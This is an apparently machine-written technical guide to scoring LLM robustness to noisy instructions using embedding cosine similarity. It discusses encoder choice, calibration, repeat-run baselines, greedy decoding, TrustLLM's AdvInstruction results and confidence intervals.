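|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| RoBERTa-Large embeddings | 27.7% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Small differences in wording may matter in instructions. For example, "List three causes of the French Revolution" and a request for an overview that concentrates on the causes share a subject but ask for different things. Their word-level F1, ignoring articles, is only 0.53, while an embedding-based score may be high. Similarly, the names "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings but refer to different places.

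The paper's results only partly support its conclusion that word-level scores outperform embedding-based ones. BERTScore, which is embedding-based, came second to F1, ahead of ROUGE-L and BLEU, and with one of the four models it beat F1 by 35.7% to 35.5%. F1's average lead of 1.3 points is also smaller than the standard deviation of the method's accuracy between runs with these models, which was about two points.

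The gap of almost ten points between F1 and the RoBERTa-Large embeddings is much more convincing. But RoBERTa-Large was trained to fill in missing words, and this version had not been trained to give similar sentences similar embeddings, as sentence encoders are. The result is a good reason not to use a general-purpose model as an encoder without further training, but it is weak evidence against sentence encoders.

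Word-overlap scores also suit this task better than they would suit a robustness test. The guessed instruction is compared with a fixed target, both texts are short, and a missing or extra requirement is a mistake. A robustness test would compare open-ended responses, such as two retirement speeches, which can differ in nearly every sentence without either containing a mistake.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang and colleagues, 2025), which Wang, Brahman and colleagues cite, uses BLEU between a model's outputs and reference answers as a training reward, and its title calls BLEU "surprisingly effective" for this. But the method needs reference answers, which a robustness test on open-ended instructions does not have.

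For open-ended outputs, word overlap works better as a supplement to embedding similarity than as the main score. A tester can set aside pairs of identical outputs and show reviewers which words changed in the rest. For A, the only change listed would be "do not", so a reviewer would see the problem at once. Pairs with high word overlap and few changes are quick to check this way, and they are also the pairs in which a single word is most likely to have reversed the meaning without changing the score much.

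## Computing the embedding similarity score

Once the clean and noisy instructions are ready, the tester computes output similarity in five steps:

1. Run the model on the clean instruction and on each noisy version, with the same settings, and save every response.
2. Pass each response through the encoder to get its embedding.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the clean output's embedding and each noisy output's embedding.
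4. Average these similarities over the noisy versions of each instruction.
5. Average the results over all the instructions.

Only the first step uses the model under test, and it usually takes the most compute. A tester who saves the responses can repeat the other steps with little compute, using a different encoder or averaging method.

### The formula

For two embeddings *u* and *v*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

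The dot product *u* · *v* multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The length |*u*| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *u*. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation.

Suppose the clean output has the embedding (3, 4, 0) and two noisy outputs have (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4). All three have length 5, because √(9 + 16) = 5. The similarities to the clean output are:

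(3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96

(3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 12/25 = 0.48

These correspond to angles of about 16 and 61 degrees. The similarity depends only on direction, so (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) have a similarity of 1 even though the second is twice as long. Many encoders, including OpenAI's according to its developer guide *Vector embeddings*, therefore scale every embedding to length 1. Scaling turns (3, 4, 0) into (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the cosine is then the dot product.

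Papers often print cosine scores as percentages, but a score of 0.96 does not mean that two speeches agree on 96% of their points.

For a whole test, the score is

score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*P*ᵢ) Σⱼ cos(E(*y*ᵢ), E(*y′*ᵢⱼ))

where E is the encoder, *N* is the number of instructions, and *P*ᵢ is the number of noisy versions of instruction *i*. In the example, the instruction's score is (0.96 + 0.48)/2 = 0.72.

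The order of averaging matters when instructions have different numbers of noisy versions, which can happen if the tester has removed versions that changed an instruction's meaning. If a second instruction has only one version left, with a similarity of 0.90, averaging by instruction gives (0.72 + 0.90)/2 = 0.81. Averaging all three similarities together gives 0.78, because the first instruction counts twice. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) also averages over the variants of each input before averaging over inputs. This keeps an instruction that is easy to perturb from dominating the result.

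### How an encoder produces an embedding

An encoder splits a text into tokens and calculates a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. It then combines these vectors into one, which is called pooling. Mean pooling takes their average. If a text has three tokens with the vectors (2, 5, 0), (3, 3, 0) and (4, 4, 0), the pooled vector is (3, 4, 0). Word order still affects the pooled vector, because each token's vector depends on the words around it.

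Google's open encoder from October 2026 produces a vector of 512 numbers for each token, averages these vectors over the text, converts the average into 768 numbers and scales the result to length 1 (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, *EmbeddingGemma 2*, 2026). Other encoders use the vector of a single token. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026), which compares four encoders on scientific papers, uses the last token's vector for Google's Gemini encoder and the Qwen3 encoders, and the vector of a special marker token for SPECTER2. It follows each encoder's recommended method, and a robustness test should do the same.

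Developers train the encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer, because pooling alone does not give similar texts similar vectors. For example, the training described in *Neurograf v1* (2026), a paper on a family of Romanian models, uses batches of 48 pairs and compares each correct pair with 47 alternatives from the same batch. It then adjusts the encoder's parameters so that the vectors of paired texts move closer together relative to the alternatives.

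The usual training penalty, or contrastive loss, for one text is

loss = −log [ e^(*s*⁺/τ) / (e^(*s*⁺/τ) + Σ e^(*s*⁻/τ)) ]

Here *s*⁺ is the text's cosine similarity to its partner, and each *s*⁻ is its similarity to one of the alternatives. The loss is near 0 when the partner is clearly closer than all the alternatives. The setting τ, also called temperature, determines how big the gap has to be. It is separate from the temperature used for sampling responses.

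Suppose a text has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and 0.7 with a single alternative. The loss is 0.31 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.00005 if τ is 0.01, so with the lower τ, training barely pushes the text and the alternative further apart. An encoder trained with a low τ can therefore reach a low loss while giving unrelated texts a similarity of 0.7. EmbeddingGemma 2 counteracts this with a penalty on the squared similarity of randomly chosen texts, which pushes the similarity of unrelated texts towards 0.

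Which texts an encoder scores as similar also depends on the pairs it was trained on. Web-search pairs teach an encoder to place a question close to its answer, even though the two don't mean the same thing. Paraphrase pairs suit a robustness test better. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained their encoder on several kinds of pairs, with a short prefix that names the task, such as search. If an encoder uses different prefixes for questions and documents, the clean and noisy outputs should get the same prefix, because a difference in prefix alone could lower their similarity.

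### Choosing the encoder

A cosine of 0.8 can indicate close similarity with one encoder and almost none with another. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six common encoders on 1,379 pairs of short texts that people had rated for similarity. The table shows how well each encoder's ranking of the pairs matched the human ranking and how many pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8.

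| Encoder | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs at 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% |
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or above. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, and e5-base did best, although its raw values were among the most inflated. Its developers trained it with a temperature (τ) of 0.01, which probably explains much of the inflation. Among pairs with a cosine similarity near 0.8, the average human rating ranged from 0.19 to 0.76, depending on the encoder.

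A model that scores 0.95 with one encoder is not necessarily more robust than a model that scores 0.85 with another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that comparative studies either use a single encoder throughout or check how much the results change with a different one. Checking adds little work because the responses are already saved. If two models swap ranks under the second encoder, the difference between them was too small to rely on. This is likely to happen fairly often with close scores. When Tacheny compared encoders on which of two text pairs was more similar, any two encoders disagreed in 8% to 15% of cases.

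A tester who needs absolute values can calibrate the encoder. Tacheny fits an increasing curve that converts each encoder's cosines into human ratings. One option is an S-shaped curve:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

Here *s* is the cosine, and *a* and *b* are chosen to fit the ratings. The curve always rises, so calibration never changes which of two pairs scores higher. Of the pairs that scored above 0.8 before calibration, people rated between 29% and 73% that highly, depending on the encoder. After calibration, that share was between 79% and 86% for all six encoders, with any of three types of curve.

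Reusing these curves for a robustness test would be risky, because only 15 of the 2,758 texts had more than one sentence. The calibrated values also no longer matched human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions. For retirement speeches, the tester would need to have people rate some pairs of speeches and then fit a new curve.

Another approach avoids the scale. *CDAE* (2026), which tests how well encoders cope with damaged sentences, finds the clean sentence closest to each damaged one and counts how often it is the original. A robustness test could similarly check whether the output from a noisy instruction is closer to the output from the clean version of that instruction than to the clean output from any other. This would be too easy to pass if the instructions had little in common, because even a poor retirement speech is closer to another retirement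 speech than to a travel plan. The check is more informative when the test contains several similar instructions, such as requests for speeches for ten different retirements.

### Responses that are too long for the encoder

Every encoder has a maximum input length. OpenAI's encoders accept 8,192 tokens, or about ten pages at the company's estimate of 800 tokens per page. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 on inputs of up to the same length. BERT, an older model that many encoders build on, accepts only 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 English words, so the text of a five-minute speech, at about 700 words, would not fit.

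Many programs cut off text beyond the embedding model's token limit without a warning. If the two speeches start alike but the one written from the noisy instruction ends with a lecture on pension savings, cutting both after 400 words could remove the lecture and produce a high score. The tester should count the tokens first and report how many responses exceeded the limit.

If a response exceeds the encoder's input limit, the easiest solution is to use an encoder with a higher limit. Otherwise, the tester can split each response into parts, encode them separately and average the embeddings. The tester should process both outputs the same way, even if only one is too long, because different processing could itself change the similarity.

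Averaging has drawbacks too. It ignores the order of the parts, so shuffling a speech's paragraphs would not change its embedding. It also dilutes local changes. Suppose all ten sentences of a clean speech have the embedding (1, 0), and the noisy speech differs only in one sentence, which has the unrelated embedding (0, 1). The averages are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), and their cosine similarity is 0.99.

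Tacheny's method for texts of several sentences would dilute such a change even more because it gives more weight to sentences close to the text's overall average. A sentence with a similarity of 0.3 to that average gets about 40% less weight than one at 0.8. This makes sense for finding a text's main subject, but a robustness test needs to detect the stray sentence. An average weighted only by sentence length is better here, and the tester can also look for the part of the noisy output that has no close match in the clean one.

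### Comparing with the clean output or between all pairs

The formula above compares each noisy output only with the clean one. Another method averages the similarity over all pairs of outputs. In the three-number example, the two noisy outputs have a similarity of 9/25 = 0.36 to each other, so this average is (0.96 + 0.48 + 0.36)/3 = 0.60, compared with 0.72 for the comparisons with the clean output alone.

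In *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025) asked models the same cybersecurity questions repeatedly and compared every pair of responses to each question. Comparing all pairs made sense because no run was a natural reference for the others. A pair passed if enough of its four similarity scores, one of which was cosine similarity, reached set thresholds. A question passed if 80% of its pairs passed, and a model passed if 80% of its questions passed. They found that cosine similarity varied very little between models, which made it less useful for comparing them.

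In a robustness test, the clean output is the baseline, so averaging over all pairs of outputs can hide the effect of noise. Suppose the clean speech is comic, but typos make the model cautious and all five noisy speeches are nearly identical formal tributes. Each noisy speech has a similarity of 0.50 to the clean speech and 0.95 to the other noisy speeches. The five comparisons with the clean speech average 0.50, which shows that the response changed. All fifteen pairs average 0.80, because ten of them compare one formal tribute with another.

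Clean comparisons have the opposite weakness, since they all depend on one clean output. If that output is unusual, every noisy output gets a low score for reasons unrelated to the typos. Running each clean instruction several times would reduce this problem. The tester can then average the similarities between each clean output and each noisy one, leaving out pairs of noisy outputs. The similarities within those noisy pairs are worth reporting separately, because they show whether noise shifts the responses in one direction or scatters them.

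### The average and the worst cases

Two models can have the same average score but fail in different ways. Suppose one model's outputs for ten noisy instructions all score 0.912, while another's score 0.96 nine times and 0.48 once. Both average 0.912, but the second model's output probably changed little in nine cases and a lot in the tenth. That tenth case may matter most to a company whose customers type their own requests.

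One option is to report the lowest similarity. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) does this for images, using the smallest cosine between any two altered versions of the same picture. But the minimum depends on how many versions the tester makes. If noise seriously changes one response in twenty, five noisy versions have a 23% chance of producing at least one such response, and twenty versions have a 64% chance. Testing more versions would therefore make the same model seem less robust, so minimums are only comparable when the number of versions is the same.

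The lower tail of the similarity scores is a steadier measure. With 200 instructions and five noisy versions of each, the tester could report the average of the lowest 100 of the 1,000 similarities alongside the overall average. The tester could also report the share of outputs below a cutoff, but the cutoff has to suit the encoder. With e5-base or gte-base, most of Tacheny's pairs scored above 0.8, even though people had rated only a quarter of them that highly.

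The low scores also show which responses to read first. Some will be harmless, like the comic toast that replaced a warm tribute. Others may be refusals or requests for clarification, which are worth counting separately because an average would mix them with ordinary changes of style.

### TrustLLM and AdvInstruction

*TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang et al., 2024) applied the method to 16 models as part of a large benchmark that also covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy and machine ethics. It used two robustness tests, one with correct answers and one without. The second, AdvInstruction, starts with 100 instructions written by GPT-4, ten on each of ten topics, such as travel, food, history and health. One instruction asks for a travel plan to Hawaii.

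GPT-4 also added the noise, using eleven methods in four groups:

| Group | Methods |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Replace keywords with similar ones; swap certain letters, such as "i" for "j" |
| Added web addresses | Put an address at the beginning or end; attach one to a word |
| Typos | Grammatical error; three, four or five misspellings; spaces inside words |
| Formatting | Add LaTeX or Markdown symbols; add HTML or similar symbols |

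This makes 1,100 noisy instructions, or 1,200 with the originals. The paper's section on robustness also gives a total of 1,200, but a table elsewhere gives 600.

Sun and colleagues chose embeddings because responses to open-ended instructions are uncertain and diverse, and BLEU and ROUGE may not fully capture their meaning. They embedded each model's outputs from before and after noise was added to the instructions, then calculated the cosine similarity between them. The encoder was OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which they called one of the most advanced available. The table shows the average over all eleven methods and three of the individual results, all multiplied by 100.

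| Model | Average | Keywords replaced | Three misspellings | Five misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70b | 97.64 | 95.94 | 98.16 | 97.71 |
| ChatGPT | 97.42 | 95.85 | 97.60 | 97.26 |
| Llama2-7b | 96.68 | 95.13 | 97.06 | 96.58 |
| Llama2-13b | 96.48 | 95.26 | 96.55 | 96.46 |
| GPT-4 | 96.36 | 95.28 | 96.56 | 96.56 |
| Vicuna-13b | 96.01 | 94.39 | 96.52 | 96.14 |
| Vicuna-33b | 95.97 | 94.75 | 96.21 | 96.17 |
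| Mistral-7b | 95.76 | 94.78 | 96.14 | 95.73 |
| PaLM 2 | 95.41 | 93.01 | 95.75 | 95.91 |
| WizardLM-13b | 95.02 | 93.93 | 95.19 | 95.04 |
| ChatGLM2 | 94.37 | 93.29 | 94.78 | 93.76 |
| Koala-13b | 94.05 | 92.73 | 94.61 | 93.40 |
| Baichuan-13b | 93.99 | 93.76 | 94.87 | 93.65 |
| Oasst-12b | 93.68 | 93.24 | 93.72 | 92.50 |
| ERNIE | 90.99 | 90.60 | 93.19 | 89.43 |
| Vicuna-7b | 88.77 | 87.99 | 88.20 | 87.59 |

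These scores are now mainly of historical interest. All the models are long out of date, and OpenAI's documentation lists the encoder, *text-embedding-ada-002*, as an older model with low performance. The test is still worth studying because its design raises most of the problems that a new test would have to solve.

Sun and colleagues concluded that most of the models showed good similarity, but ada-002 gives high scores to almost everything. A user on OpenAI's forum reports, in the post *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a similarity of 0.70 between a sentence about a recession and one about tulips. If 0.70 were typical of unrelated responses, the rescaling formula from the discussion of BERTScore would turn Llama2-70b's 0.976 into 0.92 and Vicuna-7b's 0.888 into 0.63, widening the gap between them from 0.09 to 0.29.

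One pair of sentences is weak evidence for such a baseline, and the score depends heavily on its value. In the blog post *Embeddings similarity threshold*, five words including "apple", "Facebook" and "Jamaica" have an average similarity of about 0.85 with ada-002 and about 0.43 with OpenAI's newer encoders. With 0.85 as the baseline, Vicuna-7b's score would be only 0.25. But similarity between single words is a poor guide to similarity between responses such as travel plans. The baseline should have come from comparing the models' responses to different instructions in the benchmark.

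The results for different kinds of noise are even harder to interpret. Averaged over the 16 models, replacing keywords gave the lowest similarity, 93.7, and grammatical errors the highest, 95.6. Sun and colleagues inferred that most models need extra training to cope with substitutions. But replacing a keyword with a similar one can change the request, and they describe no check that the noisy instructions still meant the same thing.

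GPT-4's scores support this reading. They fall between 96.3 and 96.7 for ten of the eleven methods and drop to 95.3 only for replaced keywords, the kind of noise most likely to have altered the meaning. ChatGPT shows the same pattern.

Misspellings, by contrast, had little effect on similarity. The average over all models fell from 95.3 with three misspellings to 94.6 with five, and GPT-4 scored 96.56 both times. Five misspellings would damage most of a seven-word instruction like "Give me a travel plan to Hawaii", so if typos were the main reason GPT-4 scored below 100, the extra two should have lowered its score further. Some of the shortfall is probably ordinary variation, since Sun and colleagues ran their generation tasks at temperature 1, but they label the whole difference from 100 as a drop in similarity in their charts.

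The models also rank differently on AdvInstruction than on questions with correct answers. For those questions, Sun and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on noisy questions minus the share of correct answers that noise turned wrong. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 came first and second by a wide margin, but on AdvInstruction they came ninth and fifth. The two rankings need not agree, because the tasks were different and output similarity measures stability rather than quality.

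### Embedding the instruction instead of the response

Some studies apply the same cosine formula to the clean and noisy input texts rather than to the responses. This measures how much the noise moved the text in the encoder's embedding space, not whether a language model would respond differently.

In *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) added one to five kinds of noise to three collections of English text and compared the embeddings of the clean and noisy versions. The table shows the mean similarity, multiplied by 100, for one and five kinds of noise.

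| Text | OpenAI | BERT | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (BEA-19) | 98 → 91 | 98 → 91 | 50 → 32 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 98 → 94 | 99 → 95 | 83 → 70 |
| Learners' sentences (JFLEG) | 92 → 79 | 93 → 80 | 11 → 6 |

Singh and colleagues concluded that language models are largely robust to such noise, with LLaMA as a surprising exception. However, the OpenAI vectors they present as GPT-4's came from text-embedding-ada-002, the encoder used in TrustLLM. If an encoder's vectors change little when noise is added, that is weak evidence about how GPT-4 responds to a noisy instruction.

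LLaMA's low scores may likewise reflect how Singh and colleagues obtained the vectors. They took them from the output end of a model trained to predict the next token, not from an encoder trained on pairs. *Neurograf* also started with a next-token model, but trained the whole model on pairs before using it as an encoder. Singh and colleagues suggest LLaMA's architecture and the very short length of most of the texts as explanations. Joining up to ten sentences improved the result by 54%, which supports the explanation based on length.

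Their own test of grammar correction gives another reason to doubt that LLaMA was so fragile. LLaMA scored 35.2 at correcting errors in the BEA-19 essays, about one point below ChatGPT's 36.1. A model that could not understand noisy text at all would be unlikely to score so close to ChatGPT.

The high scores also call for caution. BERT's scores are almost identical to OpenAI's, but *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists BERT among the models not designed to measure similarity, and Tacheny cites research showing that it gives even unrelated items high cosines. Singh and colleagues also discarded texts that shared too few words with the original after the noise was added, which raises the scores. Their noise included replacing words with antonyms, so an encoder that failed to detect the change in meaning would produce a high score.

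Comparing the clean and noisy instructions can also measure the amount of noise. Agrawal and colleagues embedded both versions of the instructions in their tests and found that performance fell more as similarity fell. The correlation between similarity and the performance drop rate was −0.70 for character edits and −0.55 for word replacements. A tester can plot output similarity against instruction similarity to see whether responses change gradually or suddenly as the noise increases. Clear labels are important because a table headed "cosine similarity between clean and noisy text" could refer to either instructions or outputs.

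### Comparing the response with a reference answer

*SEMSCORE* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) also uses the cosine similarity of embeddings, but compares each response with one written by a human expert. In the notation used earlier, SemScore is similarity(*y*, *r*), while output similarity is similarity(*y*, *y′*). SemScore therefore measures quality to the extent that the reference is good and other good answers resemble it.

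The researchers tested the embedding similarity score on 12 models and 252 instructions, ranging from blog post suggestions to coding problems. Human experts rated the responses from A to D, and the researchers checked which automatic score ranked the models most similarly to the experts. One response with the top human rating scored only 0.14 on ROUGE-L because it paraphrased the reference.

SemScore matched the human ranking of the 12 models best, with a rank correlation of 0.879, followed by BERTScore at 0.848 and ROUGE-L at 0.788. These correlations mean that, of the 66 possible pairs of models, SemScore put 4 in the wrong order, BERTScore 5 and ROUGE-L 7. SemScore's lead over BERTScore is therefore a single pair. The rankings are also based on averages over 252 responses, for models as far apart as GPT-4 and LLaMA without instruction training. They are good evidence that embedding similarity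 can separate strong models from weak ones, but little evidence that it works for a single pair of speeches.

The same study shows that pooling can affect the results. With a DeBERTa model that was not specifically trained for sentence embeddings, mean pooling gave a rank correlation of 0.870, while the vector of the special marker token gave 0.756. Aynetdinov and Akbik used the all-mpnet-base-v2 encoder for their main results and ask anyone who reports SemScore to use the same encoder or name the one they used instead.

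Their claim that negative values imply opposite meanings is less reliable, since an encoder usually gives a high positive similarity to contradictory texts, such as the two pieces of advice about tablets.

When an expert's reference answer exists, a tester can calculate SemScore for both the clean and the noisy output and subtract the two scores. Suppose both outputs score 0.80 against the reference, but their similarity to each other is only 0.60. The noise changed the response without moving it further from the reference, which the similarity between the outputs could not show on its own.

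## Separating the effect of noise from ordinary variation

A language model that samples its words can write a different speech each time it receives the same instruction. Suppose a tester runs the clean and noisy instructions once each, and the two speeches have a similarity of 0.86. The typos may have caused all, some or none of the shortfall from 1. To find out, the tester needs to know how similar two speeches from the clean instruction usually are.

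### How much responses vary without noise

Hao (2026) measured this ordinary variation in *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*. Hao studies chatbots as partners in tests of collaboration, which are hard to standardise if the chatbot replies differently to the same message.

The study used 61 messages from online chats in which pairs of people worked on science tasks. Four OpenAI models each wrote 100 replies to each message with only the message in the prompt, and another 100 with the preceding conversation included, for a total of 48,800 replies. Hao embedded the replies with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large encoder and calculated the average cosine similarity between replies to the same message. The ranges below give the lowest and highest averages among the models or pairs of models.

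| Replies compared | Message only | With the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.751–0.780 | 0.715–0.795 |
| From two different models | 0.443–0.595 | 0.475–0.604 |

Even without added noise, two replies from the same model had an average similarity of only about 0.75. If a robustness test on these messages had also given 0.75, a tester who expected 1 would have wrongly blamed the typos for the difference.

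Removing the conversation from the prompt had a much larger effect. When Hao compared each model's replies with and without it, the median similarity was only about 0.40 to 0.45.

The second row of the table matters for hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. If the provider replaces the model between the clean runs and the noisy ones, the similarity could fall by more than 0.1 for reasons unrelated to the noise. A tester can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed version of the model and mixing the clean and noisy runs in random order.

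Ordinary variation also differed between messages. In Hao's statistical analysis, the average similarity per message still had a standard deviation of about 0.09 after accounting for the model, whether the conversation was present, and how similar the replies were to a human's. Less than a fifth of the remaining variance came from some messages drawing more or less consistent replies from all the models, so a tester can't measure ordinary variation on one model and assume the same value for another.

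Adding the conversation to the prompt lowered the similarity between GPT-4o mini's replies by about 0.04 but slightly raised it for GPT-5.4. The repeat runs should therefore use the same system prompt, chat history and temperature as the noisy runs.

### The two baselines

The repeat-run baseline is the average similarity between responses to the same clean instruction. Five runs of an instruction give ten pairs to compare. The tester averages the similarity over these pairs and then over the instructions.

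The unrelated-pair baseline is the average similarity between responses to different instructions. It needs no extra runs, because one clean output from each of 100 instructions already gives 4,950 pairs.

In an invented example, a test produces these averages:

| Comparison | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Clean output and noisy output | 0.86 |
| Two clean outputs for the same instruction (repeat-run baseline) | 0.90 |
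| Clean outputs for different instructions (unrelated-pair baseline) | 0.20 |

The similarity between clean and noisy outputs is 0.86, and the similarity between repeat runs is 0.90. The noise therefore accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.14 drop from 1, and ordinary variation between runs accounts for the other 0.10.

The unrelated-pair baseline puts that 0.04 on a scale:

rescaled score = (clean-to-noisy similarity − unrelated-pair baseline) / (repeat-run baseline − unrelated-pair baseline)

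Here the score is (0.86 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.94. A score of 1 means that noisy outputs are as close to the clean ones as the clean ones are to each other, and 0 means that they are no closer than responses to different instructions. The formula for rescaling BERTScore is similar but uses 1 in place of the repeat-run baseline. It would give about 0.83 here, because it also penalises the model for its ordinary variation.

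The correction can change which of two models seems more robust. A second model with a clean-to-noisy similarity of 0.88 has a higher raw score than the first model's 0.86. But if its repeat-run baseline is 0.97, noise lowers its similarity by 0.09, and its rescaled score is only 0.88. The second model writes much the same speech every time, which raises its raw score even though typos affect it more. Running one model at a lower temperature than the other could have the same effect.

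The rescaled score also depends on which instructions are in the test. Hao found that similar messages tended to get similar replies, especially without the conversation. If every instruction in the invented test asked for a retirement speech, the unrelated-pair baseline might be 0.60 instead of 0.20, and the rescaled score would fall from 0.94 to 0.87. With the lower baseline, the score measures how far the noise moved the response towards a different subject, and with the higher one, how far it moved the response towards a speech for someone else. The tester should report all three averages as well as the rescaled score, so that readers can see the 0.04 difference.

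Rescaling magnifies errors when the two baselines are close together, which is likely with an encoder such as text-embedding-ada-002 that produces high similarity scores for almost any pair of texts. An error of 0.01 in the clean-to-noisy similarity changes the rescaled score by 0.08 when the baselines are 0.97 and 0.85, but by just over 0.01 when they are 0.90 and 0.20.

Tests with answer keys can use a similar lower reference point. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculate how often a model would answer consistently under all their configurations if its chance of being right under each one were independent and equal to its overall accuracy. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the chance of 24 correct answers in a row is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. Their models were about that accurate on film reviews but answered consistently for at least 81% of the reviews, well above this baseline.

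### When the repeat-run baseline misses a change

Noise can change a model's responses without lowering the clean-to-noisy similarity below the repeat-run baseline. If half of the clean speeches are comic, with the embedding (1, 0), and half are warm, with the unrelated embedding (0, 1), then two clean speeches match half the time and the repeat-run baseline is 0.5. If typos make every speech warm, a noisy speech still matches a clean one half the time, so the clean-to-noisy similarity is also 0.5. The rescaled score is therefore 1, even though the noise has eliminated the comic speeches.

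The tester can detect this by also comparing the noisy outputs with each other. Call the repeat-run baseline *R*, the average similarity between noisy outputs *R′*, and the clean-to-noisy similarity *C*. Then

gap = *R* + *R′* − 2*C*

If all the embeddings have length 1, the expected gap for an instruction is the squared distance between its average clean embedding and its average noisy one. For the speeches, *R′* is 1 and the gap is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If noise had no effect, the measured gap would differ from 0 only by chance. A test with several noisy versions of each instruction already produces the outputs needed to calculate *R′*.

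### Greedy decoding

Flouro and Chadwick avoid random variation by using greedy decoding, which they call essential to their measure. The model always takes the most probable token, so the same instruction should in principle produce the same response every time. The repeat-run baseline is then 1, and one clean run per instruction is enough. They conclude that any remaining variation comes from the model, not from the random seed.

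Using this method, they found that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave its most common answer to an average of only 23.8% of a prompt's rewordings. They counted matching answers instead of comparing embeddings, so this figure is not comparable with an output similarity of 0.238.

Some hosted models don't let users choose greedy decoding. Hao could set the temperature for GPT-4o mini, but not for any of the three GPT-5.4 models. Even at temperature 0, a hosted model can give different responses to the same prompt, possibly because providers process many requests together, which can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations. It is therefore worth running some clean instructions twice to check that the outputs are identical.

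Greedy decoding also doesn't keep two responses close together once they differ. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so changing one word near the beginning can change the rest of a speech. The table shows invented probabilities for the first word.

| First word | Clean instruction | Slight effect of noise | Strong effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thirty" | 41% | 39% | 50% |
| "When" | 39% | 41% | 45% |

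The first two columns describe one instruction. The typo changes the probability of each opening by only two percentage points, but greedy decoding switches from "Thirty" to "When", so the rest of the speech might also differ. With sampling, a comparison with repeat runs would show almost no effect.

The last column is for a different instruction, where "Thirty" had a 90% probability without noise. Noise reduces this to 50%, but "Thirty" is still the most likely word, so greedy decoding still chooses it. If the later choices also stay the same, the output similarity is 1. But a user sampling at an ordinary temperature would now get a different opening about half the time.

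Greedy decoding can exaggerate small effects of noise and hide large ones. It shows whether noise changes the response the model produces by picking the most probable token at each step. Repeated sampling is needed to see whether noise changes the range of responses users receive, so a test of a product that samples its responses should use the product's own settings and several runs.

Greedy decoding is still useful when a tester runs the model locally and can generate only one response per prompt. The tester can make a trivial edit to the clean instruction, such as removing the final full stop, to estimate how much of the difference comes from near-ties in probability between possible next words. If that edit lowers the output similarity as much as a typo does, the drop caused by the typo is weak evidence that typos in particular are a problem.

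### Ordinary variation in fmeval

Sampling also affects the word error rate that Amazon's fmeval uses for open-ended responses, and the formula that Schwöbel and colleagues published has no term for repeat runs. Two different but equally good retirement speeches can have a word error rate near 1, so when a model's responses are sampled, this formula could give a high score even if the typos had no effect.

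The library's code may include corrections that the paper leaves out, so the paper's formula doesn't establish what the code does. A tester can check any robustness tool by replacing the noisy prompts with exact copies of the clean ones, with sampling turned on. The average score should be close to 0 if the tool subtracts ordinary variation. Otherwise, the score shows how much change the tool would wrongly attribute to noise.

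fmeval can pass settings such as temperature to the model, so greedy decoding is an option where the model permits it. Testers can also build their own measures. The guide to AWS's *fmeval* explains how to chain steps that write a prompt, collect the model's output and calculate a score. A tester could add a second run of each clean prompt and replace word error rate with an embedding comparison.

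### How precise the averages are

Repeat runs correct for ordinary variation on average, but the result still depends on which instructions are in the test. A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this adds. If testers drew many new sets of instructions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the average for all instructions of that kind.

If the scores of 100 instructions have a standard deviation of 0.10, the calculation is

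standard error = 0.10 / √100 = 0.01

95% interval = average ± 1.96 × 0.01, or about ± 0.02

With 100 instructions, an average similarity of 0.86 therefore has an interval of 0.84 to 0.88. Halving its width would take 400 instructions. A hundred is realistic for a small test, and Schwöbel and colleagues used 100 samples from each dataset to compare models with fmeval.

To calculate a separate interval for the effect of noise, the tester should subtract each instruction's clean-to-noisy similarity from its repeat-run baseline and use the standard deviation of these differences. Some instructions produce varied responses with or without typos, and subtraction removes much of that shared variation. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect in the invented example is 0.04 ± 0.012 when their correlation is 0.8 and 0.04 ± 0.028 when they are uncorrelated.

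Scores for noisy versions of the same instruction can be correlated, so they shouldn't be treated as independent. If a model writes a different limerick every time it is asked for one, all the noisy versions of that request will probably have low scores. AWS makes about five noisy versions of each prompt in Bedrock, so a test with 100 prompts produces about 500 noisy outputs. The table shows the interval for 500 similarities with an overall standard deviation of 0.10, depending on how strongly the scores for the same prompt are correlated.

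| Correlation between versions of a prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | ± 0.009 |
| 0.5 | ± 0.015 |
| 1 | ± 0.020 |

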